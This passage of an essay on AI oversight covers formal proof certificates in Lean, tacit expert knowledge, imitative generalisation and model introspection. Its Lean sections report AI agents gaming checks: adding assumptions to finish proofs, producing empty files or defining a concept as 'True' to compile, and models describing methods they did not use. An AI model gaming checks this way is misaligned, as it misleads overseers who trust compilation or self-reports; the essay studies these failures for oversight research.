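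Definitions can go wrong more subtly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems written in Lean, includes a definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd. The first version required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But every polynomial has a coefficient of 0 for all sufficiently high powers of x, as x² + x + 1 does for x³ and above. Because 0 is even, no polynomial could meet the definition. Anyone could then have proved any claim about all such polynomials, because there were none to provide a counterexample. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, as does subtracting 3 from 2 when the numbers are whole and non-negative.

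Recent measurements suggest that AI translation into Lean used to go wrong very often and has improved quickly:

- Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages helped it produce valid code, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that the judges rejected.
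- The same study then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A judge rejected 54 of their translations, and a closer review, itself by AI, found that only four of these were real translation errors.
- Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents formalise 20 research papers on optimisation. Every project compiled with no gaps in its proofs. Experts judged 473 of the 494 items faithful, or 95.7%, but the 21 unfaithful ones were spread over seven papers.

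In Bai and colleagues' system, agents could add assumptions to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it. Some of these assumptions restored conditions that the source paper had left implicit. In one unfaithful case, the agents assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to derive. An agent that has to finish a proof can do so by changing the statement it is proving, and overseers who check only whether the code compiles will not notice.

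People can make it harder for a faulty formal statement to go unnoticed. *Formal Conjectures* attaches small test theorems to new definitions and regularly runs automated provers on open problems, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof usually means that the statement is wrong. The project has fixed 291 faulty statements, and an audit of 100 others found 14 that were unfaithful, though only three of those made the intended claim weaker. Repeated failure to find a proof can also be a sign that a statement is wrong. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an AI agent kept failing to prove three statements and kept proposing bigger rewrites of its proofs. The statements were false, but they had survived several rounds of the AI's own review before a person found counterexamples.

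*Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that such tests can never remove the need for a human reader. Its AI system first met the requirement that files compile by producing five empty ones. After a rule prohibited empty files, it defined a congruent number, a concept from number theory, as "True". Each new rule blocked one kind of failure but let another through, because checking the form of code can't establish whether it means the same as a sentence.

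How much people have to read varies enormously. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines on top of Mathlib's definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports that an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

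Overseers who use certificates therefore still rely on some tacit judgment, though less of it. An expert who reads a formal statement and sees that it matches what mathematicians mean uses much the same skill as Wei Dai's reader of an ambiguous request. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to judge a few lines and the definitions behind them, while programs handled the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the proof depends.

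### Proofs that nobody has read

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, would have thought that checking results without understanding them misses something important. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true.

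Thurston learned from his career that people do not gain understanding from correct proofs alone. Early on, he proved major theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), and other mathematicians soon left the field. He thought this was partly because only readers with a similar background could use his papers. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he pictured them, and that field grew. His proofs were enough to certify the results in both fields, but much of the knowledge he used to find the proofs was tacit, and others learned it by working with him.

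Mathematicians' reactions in 2026 divide along similar lines. Hales says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a checked proof fully serves that purpose. Others accepted the Riemann proof but immediately wanted to understand it too. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought it would take years to extract its ideas. Even the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by looking forward to work that would explain what was new.

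That work had already begun. By 22 November Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims but does not prove any of them outright. Two days after the release, mathematicians could be certain of the theorem but had no complete argument that a person could read. Scientists who use AxiomProver, an AI that proves theorems in Lean, have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) explains that people wrote the paper by hand after the AI had finished, because a paper should communicate ideas, whereas Lean code only has to pass a computer's check.

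An explanation that accompanies a checked proof can also be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore checked a different argument from the one the user supplied. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They conclude that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written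 proof is wrong.

For oversight, the loss of understanding matters mostly in later work. A person who understands a proof can often tell when a related claim is implausible, or adapt the method to a new problem. With only the certificate, they must ask for a new one each time and depend on the AI to decide what is worth proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI's part in mathematics, but they warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

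### Judgments that come with no certificate

Nothing like Lean's kernel can check most expert judgments. A radiologist who sees a hairline fracture can point to it, and a colleague who looks at the same spot may agree at once. This is a weak certificate, since the colleague needs a trained eye. When a radiologist says that a scan is normal, there is no spot to point to. Like the claim that 8,633 has no prime factor below 80, this is a claim that something is absent, but there is no equivalent of the 22 primes to try. A biopsy can settle some cases, but doctors mostly perform biopsies when someone already suspects disease, so an overlooked tumour may go unconfirmed for years.

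Formalising such judgments would not help much, because the hard part is deciding what to formalise. Engineers can prove that the software in an infusion pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams of a drug per hour, but whether that dose is safe for a frail patient is a medical question. Similarly, someone who wanted a formal proof that an AI's plan is safe would first have to define "safe", and could easily leave out a danger that an experienced person would have sensed.

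Judgments about research pose the same difficulty even in mathematics, and overseers usually have to rely on a person's or model's track record. During the months when Alpöge was guiding Claude, somebody had to decide which approaches to pursue and which to drop. The finished proof suggests that many of those decisions were good, but Lean could not have checked any of them at the time.

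## Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words that others can use

When an expert's judgment comes with no certificate, overseers can still ask the expert to write down how they made it. If the description is good enough, workers in a decomposition tree could follow the expert's method, and the judge in a debate could test a claim against it. Researchers have measured how much such descriptions leave out, first with laser physicists, surgeons and poultry workers, and more recently with neural networks.

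### Lasers that nobody could build from a description

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, chose the TEA laser to study how a skill passes from one laboratory to another, partly because anyone can tell whether a laser works. The laser uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, and its builders have to spread an electrical discharge evenly through the gas in a pulse too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

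In the summer of 1971, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. *The TEA Set* reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although there was a considerable literature by then and several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from such a laboratory.

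Collins described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram correctly showed which parts connect, but circuit diagrams don't show how far apart the parts are.

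Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the work impossible. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

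The people giving the advice often did not know what mattered either. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. The laboratories competed with each other, and one scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. A later article was far more helpful and included scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before the result was known. His study therefore shows that the descriptions physicists wrote were not enough, but not whether a better description could have been.

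Delays can last much longer than this. Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, but nobody in the West managed to repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

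Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge until a referee told him that it was the subject of his laser study. He later decided that he had been mixing up three things, which he separated in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
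- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society.

He thinks people can make the first kind explicit a bit at a time. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, he wrote that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. He thinks science could in principle explain the second kind, but he sees no way to reach the third by small steps from what is known now. For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but in his view they cannot judge how far a loaf can differ from the ideal and still be acceptable. Similarly, everyone in a martial art knows that winning by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat would not count.

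Relational knowledge should cause the least trouble for decomposition-based oversight, since a worker can get it by asking. But the worker has to know what to ask, and someone with only a circuit diagram wouldn't think to ask about the length of a lead. Collins also points out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. When written instructions fail, a designer may not be able to tell whether one more question would fix them or no amount of writing would.

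Collective knowledge includes much of the ordinary competence that every small step relies on. In the laser paper, for example, Collins noted that solving an equation depends on knowing that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. Language models have learned many such conventions from huge amounts of text, without anyone having to state them as rules.

### What experts leave out when they explain

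Surgeons who teach a procedure have good reason to be complete, so their omissions are a better test than those of competing physicists. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three expert surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for interviewing experts about the decisions and knowledge behind each step of a task. The researchers interviewed three other surgeons this way and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. They then checked which steps the first three surgeons had mentioned while teaching on video.

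| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts left out about 28 of the 46 steps, and they explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. When the researchers interviewed the same three experts, they recalled an average of 20 steps unprompted and 31 when prompted with questions, which still left 15 missing.

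The study was small, covering three experts and one operation. It may also underestimate how much experts leave out, because its reference list came from surgeons' own descriptions and so lacked anything that no surgeon could put into words. The pattern is still a problem for any plan to fill a tree's workspaces with experts' instructions. The experts were most likely to omit decisions and the knowledge behind them, and a student who watches a surgeon can see the actions but not the reasons for them.

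Programmers met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, there is this much evidence for that organism". Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher on expert systems, called getting such knowledge out of specialists the field's bottleneck. Specialists tended to give incomplete rules when they had to state them in the abstract. Builders learned to run the program on a real case instead, show the specialist where it had gone wrong, and ask what it should have taken into account. This worked better because specialists could recognise a mistake before they had to explain anything.

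In a blind comparison in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's choices of treatment at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. But people still had to examine the patients and look through the microscope, and a doctor had to tell MYCIN whether the bacteria were rods or spheres. Its builders had made much of the reasoning explicit and left the perceptual judgments to people.

### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

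Perceptual judgment ought to be harder to write down. Chick sexing is a favourite example because, as Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing*, expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. Hatcheries that produce eggs want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, weeks before their combs appear. A sexer gently presses open the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second. Professionals sex about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

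The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled over a published set of photographs of these bumps, on and off, for almost two decades without seeing how the males differed from the females. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe visiting Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asking him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the difference.

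They then gave 18 photographs, half of them of males, to 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick. After a first attempt, half of these novices spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet. It explained how to find the bump using two large lobes near the bottom of the picture. Male bumps were described as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female bumps as either flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, with sketches of each. Five professionals judged the same photographs.

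| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The novices also made different mistakes after the lesson. Before it, the photographs they found hard were only weakly related to those the professionals found hard (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the sheet described much of what the professionals were using.

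Biederman and Shiffrar in effect decomposed an intuition. They replaced "Is this chick male?" with "Where is the bump?" and "Does it bulge?", local judgments that almost anyone can make. An expert's inability to explain a skill is therefore poor evidence that nobody can explain it. The useful description came from outsiders who had a theory of which shapes people can easily tell apart. They asked the expert to point at something, which was easier than stating a rule.

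However, the novices had not become better than the professionals at the job itself. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer handling a live chick can vary the pressure to see the bump more clearly. When the photographs are weighted by how common each type is, the instructed novices score 89.8% and the professionals 84.1%, but the professionals reported about 99.4% accuracy at work. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97% lost money. At 89.8%, a novice sorting 1,000 chicks would have earned $8.98 and owed $35.70.

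The professionals said it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent most of the extra time learning very rare types, for which the simple rule does not work. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types might speed this up, but did not test one. A short rule captured most of the skill, but sexers still had to see millions of chicks to gain the last few percent, which decided whether they could make a living.

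### Searching for instructions that people can follow

Biederman and Shiffrar had an expert to interview, but there may be no such person when only a neural network has learned from the data. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano proposed and Beth Barnes set out more fully in 2021, would search for the instruction sheet automatically.

Suppose designers have many labelled photographs of dogs and want to label a second, unlabelled set, but their workers do not know the breeds. Every husky in the first set happens to be standing on snow, while some in the second set are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a white lower half means "husky", and would get the dogs on grass wrong. Imitative generalisation tries to avoid this in five steps:

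1. Take a candidate set of instructions, z, such as a description of each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible z is before they see how well it works. This gives its prior probability.
3. Have people follow z on the labelled photographs, and record how much probability they give to each correct label. This gives its likelihood.
4. People cannot do this for millions of candidates, so train one model to predict their plausibility ratings and another to predict the labels they would give. Use both models to search for the best instructions, z*.
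5. Have people follow z* on a sample of the unlabelled photographs, and train a final model to imitate them on the rest.

In symbols, where x is a photograph, y its label and D the labelled set, the search looks for

z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all (x, y) in D

People assign both probabilities, or a model predicts what they would assign. The final model trains on the same kind of photographs it will label, so it does not have to extrapolate a pattern from photographs with snow to photographs with grass. People do that when they decide which instructions are sensible.

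An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms combine. Suppose D contains 100 photographs, and the two candidate rules are "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "it is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white". Suppose also that people following either rule give the correct label a probability of 95% each time, so both rules have a log likelihood of 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1. If people give the wolf rule a prior probability of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million, the log priors are −6.9 and −13.8. The totals are −12.0 and −18.9, so the search picks the wolf rule, and people who follow it will recognise a husky on grass.

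This is stricter than asking a network to explain each prediction, because the instructions score well only if people can use them to label examples correctly. The chick-sexing sheet likewise had to improve the novices' scores.

Barnes acknowledged that words may convey perceptual knowledge poorly. Explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples, and people who look for features they can name may do worse than people who simply look. In the example above, if the wolf rule is so vague that people following it assign the correct label a probability of only 85% each time, its log likelihood falls to −16.3 and its total to −23.2. The snow rule then scores higher because, although wrong, it is easy to follow. The search can therefore favour a crude rule over a true one that people cannot put into practice.

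Adding pictures to the instructions would help, as the sketches did for the chick sexers. Barnes also described a more ambitious alternative in which z is a neural network with labeled parts. One unit might be labeled as responding to dogs' ears, and the final unit as responding to huskies. People who trust the labels can run the network and read off the results without recognizing these features themselves. A blind person could classify photographs using units labeled as responding to floppy ears and fluffy coats, but could not realistically do so using a text about pixel values.

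The perceptual skill then stays inside the network, and people have to judge whether the labels are right. Someone could label a snow-detecting unit "husky", and the label would work just as well on the first set of photographs. The scheme relies on people noticing oddities in the structure, such as a "husky" unit that responds to the background and ignores the ears and tail. Nobody knows what labels would let people access everything a large network has learned, and ARC's example of the memory-corrupting pattern suggests that some knowledge would take far more work to explain than to learn.

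### Chess ideas that passed from a machine to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that people did not have and to teach those ideas to some of the world's best players.

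They started from AlphaZero's choices between lines of play. A network represents each position as a long list of numbers, its activations. For a line that AlphaZero preferred and one that it judged worse, the researchers looked for a direction v in these numbers that satisfied

v · a⁺ ≥ v · a⁻ at every move,

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. They kept v as simple as possible by making most of its entries zero. Such a direction might stand for an idea that AlphaZero was pursuing, such as gaining space. For ideas that it was avoiding, the inequality runs the other way.

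This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked it but could learn it from example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because these were represented no better in AlphaZero's games than in grandmasters' games. Together, the two filters would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

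Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
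| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The researchers call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Studying the solutions may also just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule this out, but the experiment didn't have one.

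The researchers gave the grandmasters puzzles without verbal explanations, to avoid having to find a language for the ideas, and did not even tell them which puzzles belonged together. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put the bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues described the idea as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but warned that this description might not capture its full depth. They admitted that it was not obvious what the examples of this idea had in common.

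The study is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge. But that knowledge seems to have stayed tacit as it passed from the machine to the players, much as it did when laser builders learned by visiting each other. A grandmaster trained this way might judge AlphaZero's moves better, but would have no steps to give to a worker in a decomposition tree. The method also needs learners who already have most of the skill.

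### Models that describe one method and use another

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can answer questions about how they work, but their answers are not always true. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

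Other models also add in ways that no schoolbook describes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it. This is like moving the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten hours, moving the hand forward 9 hours from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 15.

Claude described a correct way to add and gave the right answer, so checking either one would not have revealed that it had used a different method. An expert may likewise teach the textbook method and do something else in practice. In both cases, the description and the skill were probably learned separately. Claude's training included many explanations of carrying the 1, and it learned to add by predicting the answers to sums.

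More recent studies have tested whether models can do better. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions according to certain preferences. They worked out each model's preferences from its choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to report them. At one point in training, the correlation between a model's choices and the intended preferences had risen to 0.92, and the correlation between its choices and its own reports to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when models are trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations can change along with the behaviour, even if the explanations they are trained on stay the same. The models' explanations ended up describing their behaviour better than the training explanations did.

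These results show that models' self-descriptions can be accurate, but the results mostly concern what a model tends to choose, which is easier to state than how it chooses. A person can know that they prefer window seats without knowing how their brain compares seats. Training can also make a model's report match its behaviour by coincidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without examining anything inside itself. The paper counts a report as introspective only if the model had registered the fact internally before stating it.

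### Turning a model's activations into sentences

Another approach is to translate a model's internal state into English without relying on the model's own account of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a short description, and the second predicts the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry the information needed to reconstruct them.

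In tests on three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English speakers as Russian, the descriptions pointed to the confusion and helped researchers trace it to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The descriptions also indicated that a model writing a couplet was planning to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

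Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can pick out the right activations without correctly describing what they do. A library's shelf mark is enough to find a book, but reveals little about its plot. Training also doesn't require the sentences to make sense to people. They stay in readable English because the first copy, which writes them, starts by imitating summaries that Claude wrote, and training penalises it for drifting from that style.

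Šekrst and Geld accept that the researchers checked their main findings by other means, but think those checks support weaker conclusions than the descriptions suggest. For example, some descriptions stated that a model believed it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic changed how often such descriptions appeared, but this would also happen if the activations only recorded that a prompt looked artificial. An overseer who read "the model believes this is a test" would have learned that something in the model responds to the difference between tests and real use, but not necessarily that the model has such a belief.

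The objection seems right. The reader that rebuilds the activations is a copy of the model, so it may get information from a description that a person would miss or misunderstand. Imitative generalisation suggests giving the descriptions to people instead, or to a model trained to imitate people, and measuring how much the descriptions improve their predictions of what the model will do. Others could use a description that passed this test, even if it were incomplete.

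*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether models have privileged self-knowledge. Several groups have found that models explain their own activations better than other models can, and have taken this as a sign of such knowledge. The paper argues that the advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations and any other model first has to learn to read them. The source of the advantage matters more for theories of introspection than for oversight, where an accurate description is useful however the model produced it.

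### What has been made explicit, and at what cost

People have had most success putting relational knowledge into words. Once somebody knows that the length of a capacitor lead matters, they can state it in one sentence. But the laser builders needed visits, telephone calls and failed attempts to find this out, and even skilled interviewers recovered only about two-thirds of the surgeons' list from any one expert. Designers who want fuller instructions should question several experts, have them work through real cases, and then watch a novice try to follow the result.

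Perceptual knowledge can sometimes be made explicit too, if a simple cue lies behind it and someone finds the cue. The chick-sexing sheet took a minute to read, but writing it required an expert with 50 years of practice and two psychologists who knew what kind of difference to look for. Other skills may not have such a cue. A radiologist may be combining hundreds of weak signs, and a list of them could be too long to use. Learners still needed examples for the rarest chicks and for AlphaZero's ideas. Collective knowledge is the hardest to make explicit. Collins does not expect anyone to write it down soon, and every scheme that uses human workers relies on them already having it.

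In all the successful cases, people could also check whether the words or examples had worked. The laser either fired or did not, chick sexers could settle a dispute by cutting the chick open, and AlphaZero's move was the answer to each puzzle. Checks like these let designers keep revising an expert's instructions until novices do as well as the expert. When no such check exists, a description that covers 20 of 46 steps can look as complete as one that covers them all, both to the expert who gave it and to the overseer who has to rely on it.

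## Whether judging in steps is more or less accurate than judging as a whole

An incomplete description of a skill can still be good enough, as MYCIN's rules for choosing antibiotics were. So how much overseers lose by splitting up a judgment depends on how often the split version is right. Psychologists have compared judging in steps with judging as a whole since the 1950s, and AI researchers have recently made similar comparisons with language models.

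### Formulas against experts' overall judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of two ways to make a prediction from the same file. In clinical prediction, an experienced person reads the file and forms an overall judgment. In mechanical prediction, a formula combines the entries in a fixed way, for example by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. The formulas were usually more accurate. About ten years later Meehl could find only one study in which the clinicians had done better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that one.

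Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, a smaller advantage than Meehl's record might suggest. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

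Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with the teachers' ratings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A formula based on exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college had a correlation of 0.38, which rose to 0.48 when the three measures were weighted equally. The 0.19 may understate the committee's accuracy, since it comes from only 23 students and nobody could follow up the applicants the committee had turned down.

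Equal weighting is simple. Dawes compares an applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants' scores ran from about 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. If each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first applicant gets 0.83 for the exam and 0.30 for grades, a total of 1.13. The second gets 0.60 and 0.70, a total of 1.30, and ranks higher.

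Dawes's explanation is that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Somebody had to know that grades matter and that higher grades are a good sign, but once that person had chosen the measures, a crude sum combined them better than the committee did.

Formulas can even beat the experts they copy. Researchers fit a formula to an expert's judgments, without using the true outcomes, and then use it in place of the expert. Goldberg did this with 29 clinical psychologists making diagnoses from personality-test results, and 26 of them did worse than the formula that copied them. Dawes thinks this works because people are inconsistent, whereas the formula applies their usual weights every time. If so, distillation could have the same benefit, because a model trained on a person's tacit judgments may learn the pattern without some of the noise.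 The advantage is not always clear, though. When 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their formulas. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, most of the formulas did better than the officers they copied.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study shows most clearly that experts can go wrong when they combine their observations into an overall judgment. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated particular features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had survived. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. But a formula that combined the doctors' own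 ratings of the features did predict survival.

The doctors had seen things that mattered but did not use them well in their overall ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because Einhorn fitted it to survival times, while the doctors were rating severity. Even so, it is good evidence that an expert's overall impression can be less informative than the observations behind it. The decomposition was also very modest, since one trained person saw the whole biopsy and answered several questions about it, and the formula only combined the answers.

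These results depend on conditions that overseers often won't have. Dawes's claim covers cases where the expert and the formula work from the same information, already coded as numbers. Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Such facts are too rare and varied to list in advance, like the exceptions in Byrnes's account of programming.

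Each measure also has to affect the judgment in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Higher grades are a good sign in nearly any applicant. But in the parity problem, an extra 1 can change the answer from odd to even or from even to odd, so no set of weights will help, even though the problem is easy to split using another rule.

### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists sometimes say that a scan looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second and asked how likely they would be to call the patient back. The radiologists did better than chance but could not say even roughly where the abnormality was.

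Researchers score such tests with d′ ("d prime"), which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling normal from abnormal. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reports a d′ of 1.16 for glimpses of a single breast with a lesion, which corresponds to about 72% correct on an even mix of normal and abnormal images. For images of the patient's other breast, which had no visible lesion, d′ was still about 0.6, or 62% correct.

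This judgment seems to come at least partly from many weak local impressions, even though there was nothing in the second breast to point to. Evans and colleagues also showed radiologists small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast, and found a weak signal even in patches without a lesion (a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40). If eight such patches carried independent information, combining them perfectly would multiply d′ by √8, to between 0.93 and 1.13. Radiologists did less well than that with the whole of the other breast, so the patches probably carry overlapping information. A scheme that split up the image could still keep some of the overall impression.

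Whether the signal survived decomposition would depend on the question workers were asked. Workers asked only whether each of the eight patches contains a lesion would correctly answer no every time, and the signal would be lost, but they would pass some of it on if they could rate how abnormal each patch looks. Either way, the workers would have to be radiologists, because untrained people cannot detect the signal.

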